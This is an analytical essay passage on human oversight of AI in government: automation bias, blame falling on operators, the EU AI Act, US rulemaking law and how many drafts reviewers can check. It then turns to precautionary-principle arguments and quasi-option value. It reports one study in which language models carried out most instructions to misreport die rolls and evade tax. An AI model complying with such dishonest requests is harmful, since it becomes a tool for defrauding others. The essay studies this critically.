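Official approval would be a weak safeguard if officials accepted whatever the machine gave them. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

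Green found that most research contradicted the assumption behind these policies, that people can reliably correct an algorithm. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges did often overrule programs that recommended releasing defendants before trial, but this led to more people being locked up. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

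In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested advice from chatbots on 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. The 31 who worked without a chatbot got 49 per cent right on average. The other 94 saw a suggested answer with every question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 per cent. The most accurate suggestions raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points. But wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 18 points on questions that 38 per cent of unaided caseworkers got right. The drop was largest on easy questions, where wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct answers by about two-thirds.

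The caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot had almost nothing to do with how accurate it was. They accepted bad advice and rejected good advice, and even with a perfect chatbot they got about a third of the hard questions wrong. Once the chatbot was more than about 80 per cent accurate, they would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. This is a problem for anyone who defends human approval as a way to reduce errors, because a reviewer may introduce more errors than they remove. It is less of a problem for those who want people to approve rules because people ought to be in charge.

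Experience only partly protects people from following an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80 to 20 per cent, and that of very experienced ones from 82 to 46 per cent.

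Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify a military target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' training may be the reason, but the comparison cannot prove it, and fewer than half of those contacted took part. The researchers also warn about the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's answer when it is right. In their account, the crew of the USS Vincennes did this in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

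Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. However, the trial does not show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

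Officials who review regulations are experts doing their own jobs, so they may do better than online workers. But checking a regulation is slow work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Most of these experiments also used questions with a correct answer, whereas nobody can mark a weight limit right or wrong in the same way. An official who has deferred to a model on a trade-off may therefore never find out.

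Bias in the machine's advice can be equally hard to notice. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, ran an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one application at a time has little chance of spotting a pattern across thousands. An official approving a regulation faces a similar problem, because its effects on different groups are spread over many people and most appear only after the official has signed.

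### Cheating through a machine

Officials may also use a machine to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a die game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and were paid, in cents, the number they reported for each roll, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. In two studies with 597 and 801 participants, honesty depended heavily on how people instructed the machine.

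| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who wrote explicit rules had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die showed a one, while those who turned the dial to profit could leave the method to the machine. By the tracking condition, the second group still had control even though they avoided having to say what they wanted, because the machine responded to their wish for money.

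In a later study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They did not ask the machines to cheat significantly more often than the humans, but the machines complied more often. Across the die game and a second game about evading tax, the human agents carried out between 25 and 40 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction worked best at stopping the models. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

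The sums were tiny, and a regulation is far more public than a private die roll. Even so, these results suggest that approving a machine's rule is morally easier than writing the same rule. Robodebt's officials had to put averaging into words, which gave the lawyers something to object to. If they had asked a model for the rule that would recover the most money, it might have produced averaging without anyone proposing it. The results also support the worry that a minister who changes a machine's goal would not meet the resistance that a road agency's engineers might put up.

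Officials can reduce the temptation by stating the main trade-offs in their instructions. "Recover as much money as possible" is like the dial. "Recover overpayments, and never demand money unless we have evidence of what the person earned in that fortnight" is more like an explicit rule, because anyone who wanted to bill innocent people would have to delete the requirement for evidence.

### Blame for the nearest person

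In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person who oversees a machine they barely control can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the operator can take the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Many accounts blamed them, although the designers had given them a misleading light. Elish's cases show how blame can fall on the wrong people, but not how often it does.

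Green thinks oversight policies invite the same injustice. If a policy requires a caseworker to approve every result, the agency and the software's vendor can blame the caseworker for each error. The policy also makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm, since the algorithm's defenders can promise that a person will catch its mistakes. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that a risk-scoring tool was imperfect, but allowed its use in sentencing on the grounds that judges would exercise discretion.

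Operators are sometimes at fault. A caseworker who notices that a student with no income has been billed $4,290, and approves the bill anyway, deserves some blame. The tracing condition helps us decide when an operator is to blame. If the caseworker had no time to look, did not know how the program calculated debts, or would have lost their job for refusing, we should trace the error back to whoever designed the job. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal for weapons assigns responsibility more fairly than most oversight policies, because the person who accepts it is senior and does so in advance.

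### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. This duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027.

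The AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name, a feature that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Companies must enable overseers to remain aware of this bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, because a caseworker who knows that chatbots make mistakes still has to work out which suggestions are wrong.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Green objects that an organisation could escape the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. European regulators have said that token human involvement does not count. The EU's Court of Justice also narrowed the loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that calculating a credit score can itself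 be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

Neither law does much about rules that AI has drafted. Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and policing but not drafting regulations. A bank that uses AI to reject one loan application may therefore need closer human oversight than a ministry that uses AI to draft the rule for all loans.

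American law does cover the drafting of rules, though not with AI in mind. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside regulations that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency can fail this test by ignoring an important part of the problem or giving an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argues that an agency may also fail if it only proofreads a model's draft, because the law requires the agency itself to consider the relevant factors and answer the public's comments. He calls such arguments reasonable but untested. To support them, he cites courts that have insisted that responsibility for a policy "remains with the agency rather than the computer".

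By August 2026, former federal officials were warning that courts might overturn rules on these grounds, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, said that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. This need not invalidate a rule, because a court examines the reasons an agency has published. The legal risk is greater when a model summarises public comments. If it leaves out a serious objection, the agency will not answer it, and the people who raised it can point this out in court.

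Two older US Supreme Court rulings show why rubber-stamping would be hard to prove. In 1936 the Court considered an order by the Secretary of Agriculture setting maximum charges at the Kansas City stockyards. It held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that whoever makes the decision has to consider the evidence. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that the Secretary should never have had to testify about how closely he had studied the record. An official who signs a regulation without reading it may be violating the first ruling, but the second makes this difficult to discover. If a model wrote competent reasons for a rule, a court could uphold the rule even though nobody at the agency ever held those reasons.

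### How many drafts people can review

In *Some First Principles*, Jordan Ascher argues that agencies should produce no more AI-written text than their staff can properly evaluate. This limit would not depend on courts discovering what officials had read.

Suppose an agency has 20 reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 32,000 hours together. If it issues 16 rules a year, reviewers can spend 2,000 hours on each. If it then starts using a language model, like the Department of Transportation with its 20-minute drafts, and produces 100 drafts a year, they can spend only 320 hours on each. Humans still approve every rule, but they have 84 per cent less time to review each one.

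Under Ascher's proposal, the agency would first have to decide how much review a rule needs. If each rule still needs 2,000 hours, the agency can issue only 16 a year, however fast the model writes. If 1,200 of those hours used to go on drafting, a proper review may take 800 hours, and the agency can issue 40 rules. An agency in a hurry could declare that 320 hours is enough, so the proposal needs some way to check the figure, such as planting errors in a few drafts and counting how many the reviewers find in 320, 800 and 2,000 hours. This would fit Green's remedy, which is to make agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

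Ascher wants agencies to review a rule more closely when a mistake in it would do more harm. If the drafts on the ten most dangerous subjects kept their 2,000 hours each, the other 90 drafts would share 12,000 hours, or about 133 each. That may be plenty for a rule that changes the address on a form, but it is far too little for a brake standard that somebody has wrongly classed as routine. People would therefore have to sort the drafts carefully.

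Some tasks would fail Ascher's test because checking the model's answer takes as much effort as doing the work, and he thinks an agency should not use a model for them. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a rule fits one court decision, but to confirm a model's claim that the rule fits every relevant decision, the lawyer would have to repeat the search. Summaries of public comments may have the same problem, though Ascher suggests an agency could try the model on old comments and compare the results with what its staff wrote at the time.

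Even with enough hours, reviewers may defer to the machine, as Ascher acknowledges. The food-stamp caseworkers spent about as long on each question with a chatbot (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds), and wrong suggestions still misled them. An agency could ask its reviewers to write down their own answers to the main trade-offs before they see the model's, much as the West Point cadets identified the target before they got advice. This would take up some of the time the model saves, but it would leave a record of what the reviewers thought and force them to think about the trade-offs themselves.

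The limit also means that the agency sets aside some drafts that might have saved lives. The agency could avoid this by hiring enough people to give all 100 drafts the 2,000 hours that each rule used to get. It would need 125 reviewers.

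## When uncertainty justifies a pause

When an agency shelves a draft rule until someone has time to check it, the agency gives up any good the rule would have done in the meantime. The pause claim would require a similar sacrifice for any technology whose benefits are uncertain, even if no one expects it to do harm. Official statements of caution require less, because they all apply only where there is a possible harm.

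### The pause claim and its relatives

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, a government that faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. If officials suspect that a pesticide is wiping out river fish, for example, they can't delay just because biologists still disagree about how it does so. But Principle 15 doesn't order them to act, and they can still delay if the measures would cost too much.

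Thirty-two scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists agreed on a stronger version in 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The text calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious. It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

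Proponents have to prove that the activity is harmless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* corrects the common misreading that they must prove this with complete certainty. They have to reach some threshold of evidence before they go ahead, whereas under the usual arrangement opponents have to reach one before a regulator steps in. Neither side has to show that the activity does any good.

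The World Charter for Nature of 1982, an older text, comes closer to the claim that uncertainty justifies a pause. In it, the United Nations asked proponents to show that "expected benefits outweigh potential damage to nature", but only for activities likely to pose a significant risk.

| Version | What triggers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | An activity is likely to pose a significant risk to nature. | Proponents show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. The activity does not proceed while people do not fully understand its possible adverse effects. |
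| Rio Declaration, 1992 | There is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. | Governments do not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | An activity raises a threat of harm to health or the environment. | People take precautionary measures, and proponents bear the burden of proof. |
| Pause claim | A technology's benefits are uncertain. | Its use waits. |

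Suppose a company wants to sell a garden lamp that it thinks will ripen tomatoes faster, but nobody has tested whether it does. The lamp is as safe as any other, though its light might confuse a few moths. The Rio Declaration and the World Charter don't apply, because the possible harm is too small. The Wingspread statement might apply, since it sets no minimum level of harm, and the company might have to fit a shade or show that the moths will be fine. The company could then sell the lamp even if the lamp did nothing for tomatoes. Only the pause claim would prevent sales until someone had tested the lamp on tomatoes.

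That seems excessive for a lamp, but many countries treat medicines in much this way. A company must show that a new drug works and is safe enough before doctors can prescribe it. The rule is meant to prevent harm, since drugs have side effects and a patient who takes a useless one may go without a treatment that works. Medicines are therefore a good precedent for a pause only when an unproven benefit has to make up for a significant risk.

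### Jonas and the priority of bad forecasts

The philosopher Hans Jonas never used the term "precautionary principle", but many people trace its theory to his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes his rule "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". The argument for it is roughly this:

1. Modern technology can have effects large enough to threaten humanity as a whole.
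2. People cannot predict these effects reliably.
3. Nobody may gamble with the existence or the essential nature of humanity.
4. So when forecasts of such effects conflict, people should act on the bad ones.

Jonas also thought that people have to work at fearing slow disasters. People easily fear a nuclear war, but hardly anyone fears for descendants they will never meet. He wanted people to imagine slow disasters deliberately, partly because we often discover what we value only when we picture losing it.

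Critics object that anyone who discounts good news but not bad news will end up with distorted beliefs, which would damage science and might do more harm than good. Defenders can reply that caution belongs in decisions and need not affect beliefs. For example, toxicologists often divide the dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100 to set a limit for people. They do this to leave a margin for what they don't know, not because they believe people are exactly 100 times more sensitive.

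Warnings of the kind Jonas wanted are also hard to check afterwards. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his remark that it would be unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, since they gave the warning to prevent the disaster. That is fair, but when no disaster follows, a warning that was wrong looks just as successful as one that worked.

Premise 3 limits how far Jonas supports the pause claim. His rule applies only when the survival or nature of humanity is at stake, and it requires a forecast of harm. It gives no reason to delay the lamp or most medicines.

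### Gardiner and the best worst case

When the probabilities are unknown, the maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, the first is the maximin choice. Few people would want to live by a rule that requires giving up the chance of 8 more to avoid the chance of 1 less.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) proposed using maximin only under three conditions, which he took from John Rawls, and he developed the idea in a 2006 paper:

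1. The people deciding do not know the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them.
2. They care little about what they might gain by taking the risk.
3. The risky options have outcomes they cannot accept.

The 2006 version adds that the bad outcomes must be realistic, so a far-fetched disaster cannot trigger the rule. Gardiner argued that climate change meets the conditions because some of its possible effects are catastrophic, their probabilities are unknown, and economists had put the cost of stabilising emissions at about 2 per cent of world production.

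*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that this rule captures people's intuitions even in the central cases, and argues that a mixed set of practices from navigation does better. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any sensible rule would recommend giving up very little to avoid a catastrophe, while most real disputes involve hard trade-offs. Steel is right that Gardiner's rule is little help with those, but easy cases occur too, and it is useful to be able to recognise them.

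The pause claim does not fit the second condition well. People with a fatal illness may have no idea whether a new drug will work and still care enormously about the chance that it will. An uncertain benefit can still be important, so being unsure that something helps does not show that we can do without it.

Cautious rules can also contradict one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying and that an iron compound might save. The example scores the iron's harm to animals that drink there at −5 and the death of the lake at −12.

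| | The iron would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake would die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, because its worst outcome is −12 and that of adding iron is −17. The minimax regret rule instead compares how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in the same column. Adding iron could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by 7, so adding iron is better under this rule. Hansson thinks maximin is the truly precautionary rule because it avoids the worst case. Supporters of minimax regret value it because it counts the benefits people would miss out on. Advice to be careful therefore doesn't settle whether to wait.

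### Taking risks for other people

A less extreme approach is to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, illustrates this with two policies and their effects on future people. If industry is free to pollute, there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster worth −10,000, and otherwise life is worth 500. If governments limit emissions, the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, but otherwise life is worth 0. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives −25 for letting industry pollute and −100 for limiting emissions, so letting industry pollute has the higher total.

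Someone more cautious might give 12 per cent of the weight to the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, and 2.5 per cent to the worst 1 per cent. Free industry then scores about −760 and the limits about −250, which reverses the result. Buchak thinks both attitudes are reasonable, and that each person may choose between them for their own life. She argues that when we choose for others and don't know their attitude, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. For example, a driver who finds the back seat belts broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late.

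*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) similarly argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. This may be the most promising defence of pausing, because it explains why delay should be the default when the risk falls on people who haven't agreed to it. Under this defence, unlike the pause claim, a large enough benefit can still outweigh the danger, and people who know the risk and want to take it may do so.

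### Whether caution forbids itself

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. He describes them as "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because every option carries some risk. If a government bans a pesticide to protect fish, harvests may fall, or farmers may switch to something worse, so a rule against anything that might do harm forbids both the pesticide and the ban. Sunstein had accepted in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the principle might do some good by drawing attention to neglected problems, but he thought this could not save it.

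One reply is that a precaution concerns only the danger it is meant to prevent. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is guarding against infection, and on this view the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel rejects this reply, arguing that nothing justifies ignoring a precaution's serious side effects.

His own answer is that precautions must be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also count against it. The efficient precaution is the cheapest one that passes this test. Suppose biologists have found dead fish downstream of fields sprayed with a pesticide, while the fear that a ban would cause hunger is only a guess. A rule against anything that might conceivably cause disaster would forbid both the pesticide and the ban, but a rule that requires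 scientific evidence of harm would forbid only the pesticide. If keeping the spray 20 metres from the river would protect the fish as well as a ban at lower cost, it is the efficient choice.

Steel answers Sunstein's general charge by showing how a principle can recommend a precaution without also condemning it. Martin Peterson makes a more formal argument, that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem disputes three of that argument's premises in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*

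The pause claim does worse on consistency. It avoids paralysis only because it covers technologies and exempts the decision to delay them. But if a technology's benefits are unknown, so are the benefits of delaying it. Applying the same standard to both would mean putting off the pause until its benefits were clear. Defenders can keep the exemption if they have a reason to treat delay as safer, such as a danger of irreversible harm. They would have to add that reason themselves, because the pause claim does not mention danger.

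### Who loses when a technology waits

A person injured by a new machine usually knows what happened, but someone who dies because a better treatment arrived two years late may never have heard of it, and their relatives may not have either. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to delay too often. The patients whom a delay would have killed could not have come forward to object when the hospital was considering its dosing program, which made fewer serious errors than doctors.

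Waiting also protects existing technologies from being replaced. A factory may have cleaned its parts for fifty years with a solvent no one has tested. If regulators require proof of benefits for a new solvent but not for the old one, the workers keep breathing the old one. Defenders of waiting can answer that familiar products at least have a track record, but that record is useful only if someone has documented the products' effects. They could be more consistent and demand proof for old technologies too, though a government that did so would have to take many products off the market.

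Moving too quickly can also harm people. Regulators often ignored early warnings because nobody had proved a causal link. By the time scientists had established that asbestos causes lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The burden of proof also affects what people find out. A company that can sell a product until someone proves it dangerous has little reason to look for dangers. If it must supply evidence of safety first, it has to run the tests, and it is usually better placed to do so than its customers. This is a good reason to ask companies for evidence of benefit as well when their products carry risks.

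The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. Under this principle, the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, and anyone who wants a restriction must justify it. People should judge risks by the available science rather than popular fears, consider the opportunities a restriction would prevent, and keep restrictions in proportion to the danger. More points out that hardly anyone understood the most useful inventions when they were new. Requiring proof of benefits before allowing any invention might have stopped some of them for good, because people often learn what a thing is for by using it.

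More's point about inventions is weaker than it looks, because people remember the successes. Asbestos also seemed useful. His principle is most convincing when inventors and willing customers take the risks themselves, as with the lamp, and much less so when the risks fall on others, who would have to prove the danger before they could stop it and might not be able to until they were ill. But even people who reject the rest of his argument can reasonably accept his demand to count lost opportunities, which Steel's efficiency requirement also supports.

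### A vaccine and a shampoo

Suppose an epidemic is killing thousands of people a week. A new vaccine has produced antibodies in 300 volunteers and made none of them seriously ill, but nobody knows whether it prevents the disease. The pause claim implies that everyone must wait, because the vaccine's benefits are uncertain. The Rio Declaration's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. The epidemic is the serious threat and the vaccine is a measure against it, so uncertainty does not justify withholding the vaccine.

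Plain maximin would also recommend waiting, for the same reason it recommended leaving the lake alone. The worst possible outcome is to vaccinate millions of people, find that the vaccine has a dangerous side effect, and have the epidemic continue anyway. Gardiner's restricted rule doesn't recommend waiting, because it doesn't apply when people care a great deal about what they might gain, as they do in an epidemic.

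There is still a reasonable case for some delay. Vaccines go to healthy people, and a useless one might encourage them to take risks they would otherwise avoid. But regulators could release the vaccine in stages, first to volunteers in a large trial, then to those in the greatest danger, and then more widely as results come in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall thinks a good precaution should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. A staged release can do both, while a complete pause would produce no new evidence.

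Suppose a company has a new chemical that makes shampoo shimmer. Existing ingredients do this almost as well, so waiting would only leave shampoo slightly duller. The chemical washes into rivers and doesn't break down, and early tests suggest that it builds up in fish. Nobody knows how likely it is to reach drinking water or what it would do there. If it could cause lasting illness, the case meets all of Gardiner's conditions, and the Wingspread statement would require the company to show that the chemical is safe.

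Almost everyone would sooner delay the chemical than the vaccine, but the pause claim as worded implies the opposite. The chemical is certain to make the shampoo shimmer, which is a tiny benefit, while the benefit of the vaccine is highly uncertain and might be enormous. Delaying the chemical is reasonable because people would lose little by waiting and might avoid a serious harm that they never agreed to risk.

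A more defensible claim would therefore be that a technology should wait when there is credible evidence that it could seriously harm people who have not accepted the risk, and when the benefits it would likely bring during the delay are too small or too doubtful to justify that risk. Uncertainty about benefits is not enough by itself to justify a pause, but it still counts, because a doubtful benefit is a weaker reason to expose someone to danger.

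### Who may start a pause and who may end it

Under the revised claim, someone must still judge when evidence is credible and when a benefit is too doubtful. Scientists can report that a vaccine prevented 60 per cent of infections in a trial and how far that figure might be off, but they cannot determine from the trial how much evidence is enough. Steel describes an argument that this depends on whether it would be worse to restrict something harmless or to release something harmful. If regulators demand stronger proof, more patients die waiting, but if they accept weaker proof, more die of side effects. The standard of proof is therefore a main trade-off, which under the authority claim only people should decide.

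Software could apply a standard that officials had chosen, such as lifting the pause once a vaccine has prevented 60 per cent of infections. But if officials programmed it to wait until the benefits were "sufficiently clear", the software would be making the trade-off, like the harbour software with a vague goal.

Some people are better suited to make the decision than others. The company knows the most about its product but has the strongest reason to call the benefits proven, while a rival that sells the old product has a reason to call them doubtful. The Wingspread statement requires an "open, informed and democratic" process that includes everyone who might be affected. Principle 10 of the Rio Declaration gives individuals access to the information that public authorities hold about the environment, a chance to take part in decisions, and effective access to the courts. To meet these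 requirements, governments have to hear from patients waiting for a vaccine as well as from people who fear it.

Jonas was less confident in democracy. He considered whether averting an ecological disaster might require a well-meaning tyranny and even mass deception, and critics have accused him of authoritarianism. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings meant to frighten people into changing while they were still free to choose. That may be the fairest reading. A government that deceived its citizens into accepting a pause would leave them unable to judge whether the pause should continue.

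Future people cannot take part in the decision, although a chemical that never breaks down may affect them most. Buchak notes that a small group can decide for a larger one that has authorised it, as voters authorise a parliament, but that future people have authorised nobody. On her view, this gives those who decide a reason to be more careful on future people's behalf. It does not entitle any official, expert or campaigner to speak for them.

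A pause is itself a rule, so it matters who can end it. If it continues until someone lifts it, those who want the technology have to win the argument, whereas if it expires after a year unless the legislature renews it, those who want to keep waiting do. When neither side can persuade the other, this choice determines whether the pause continues. It would be reasonable to let a regulator start a short pause quickly, since harm may occur before a debate is over, and to require a legislature's vote for a long one. The regulator should also publish in advance what evidence would end the pause. Otherwise, opponents of the technology could ask for another study every time a result went against them.

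A pause must also leave some way to get that evidence. If its rules forbid trials as well as sales, the benefits will be as uncertain in twenty years as they are today, and under the original pause claim nobody could ever justify ending the pause.

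## How to tell whether waiting is worth its cost

If officials delay a vaccine for testing during an epidemic, more people will die if the vaccine works, but the delay may save lives if it doesn't. Officials need a way to compare these outcomes. Economists have had one since 1974, when two papers reached similar conclusions about irreversible decisions.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. A planner would normally choose the option with the higher expected value, the sum of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. That works if the planner must decide today. But if the decision can wait a year, the planner can leave the forest standing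 and still build the road later, after learning, for example, whether the forest contains a valuable medicinal plant. If the planner builds now, that discovery would come too late to save the forest.

Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of waiting when planners may learn something before taking an irreversible step. Planners who only compare averages leave it out, so they take irreversible steps too often. Henry showed that this is true even of planners who are indifferent to risk, so the argument doesn't depend on maximin or any other special caution about bad outcomes.

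In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes this kind of precaution as paying a premium to stay flexible while new information comes in. That premium can be too high. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) concludes that investors should go ahead with a project only when delaying it would cost more than the expected value of the new information.

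### A soil additive

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let farmers use a new soil additive. The additive has a 70 per cent chance of being good, which would be worth $100 million, and a 30 per cent chance of slowly and permanently poisoning the soil, for a net loss of $150 million. Waiting a year would shrink the gain or the loss by a tenth, because farmers would use the additive for less time.

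| Choice | Calculation | Expected value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Use it now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 | 25 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 | 63 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.9 × 25 | 22.5 |
| Wait for a test that misses a fifth of bad cases | 0.9 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 150) | 54.9 |
| Use it now, if a bad result would cost only 20 to reverse | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 | 64 |

Using the additive now is better than banning it permanently, which is worth $0. Waiting is better than both if scientists can find out during a one-year pause whether the additive poisons soil, because the government can then approve it only if it doesn't. The pause avoids an expected loss of $45 million and costs $7 million in lost harvests, so waiting is worth $38 million more than using the additive now. The government can still impose the permanent ban after the year ends.

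If scientists learn nothing, or nobody acts on what they learn, the government faces the same gamble a year later, and the gamble is worth a tenth less. Robodebt's officials, for example, went ahead despite their department's own evidence against averaging. A longer pause for more tests would not have helped, because they would have ignored the results.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines quasi-option value as the difference between the value of waiting with the chance to learn and without it, which is $40.5 million here. It can never be negative, but waiting can still be a mistake. If the delay destroyed 70 per cent of the additive's value, waiting would be worth $21 million with learning and $7.5 million without, a quasi-option value of $13.5 million. Using the additive now would still be worth more, at $25 million. With a perfect test, waiting stops being worthwhile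 once the delay destroys about 64 per cent of the additive's value.

Even if the test misses a fifth of bad cases, waiting is worth more than twice as much as immediate use. Being able to reverse the damage matters more than the test's accuracy. If farmers could clean the soil so that a bad result cost only $20 million in total, using the additive now would be slightly better than waiting for a perfect test. Waiting becomes better once a bad result costs more than about $23 million.

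Uncertainty alone does not make a pause worthwhile. The additive has the same 70 per cent chance of being good in every row of the table, but the best choice depends on what people can learn and what they can undo.

There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but estimating the forests' ordinary benefits properly mattered considerably more. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost they placed on committing immediately instead of taking another year to learn was more than 75 per cent of the average amount they were willing to pay, though the sample was small.

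### When nobody knows the odds

Nobody can say whether a really new technology has a 70 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of a good result, but officials can still work out which probabilities would change their decision. If the test is perfect, waiting is the better choice unless the additive is more than about 94 per cent likely to be good. An official who puts the chance at 50 per cent and one who puts it at 90 can therefore agree to wait.

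This method fails if the plausible range includes the switching point, or if nobody has thought of the harm that will occur. A test for poisoned soil won't reveal that the additive gives farm workers asthma. Waiting may still help if it produces better estimates or reveals new kinds of harm, but officials cannot calculate in advance what such a discovery is worth.

### When waiting does permanent harm

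In the example, delay costs only money. In an epidemic, people die during the delay, and their deaths are at least as irreversible as poisoned soil. Suppose the epidemic will last 50 weeks and a working vaccine would save the same number of people each week. Each week of waiting then loses 2 per cent of the vaccine's value. If the other proportions were the same as for the additive, a trial that revealed the truth would be worthwhile only if it took less than about 32 weeks.

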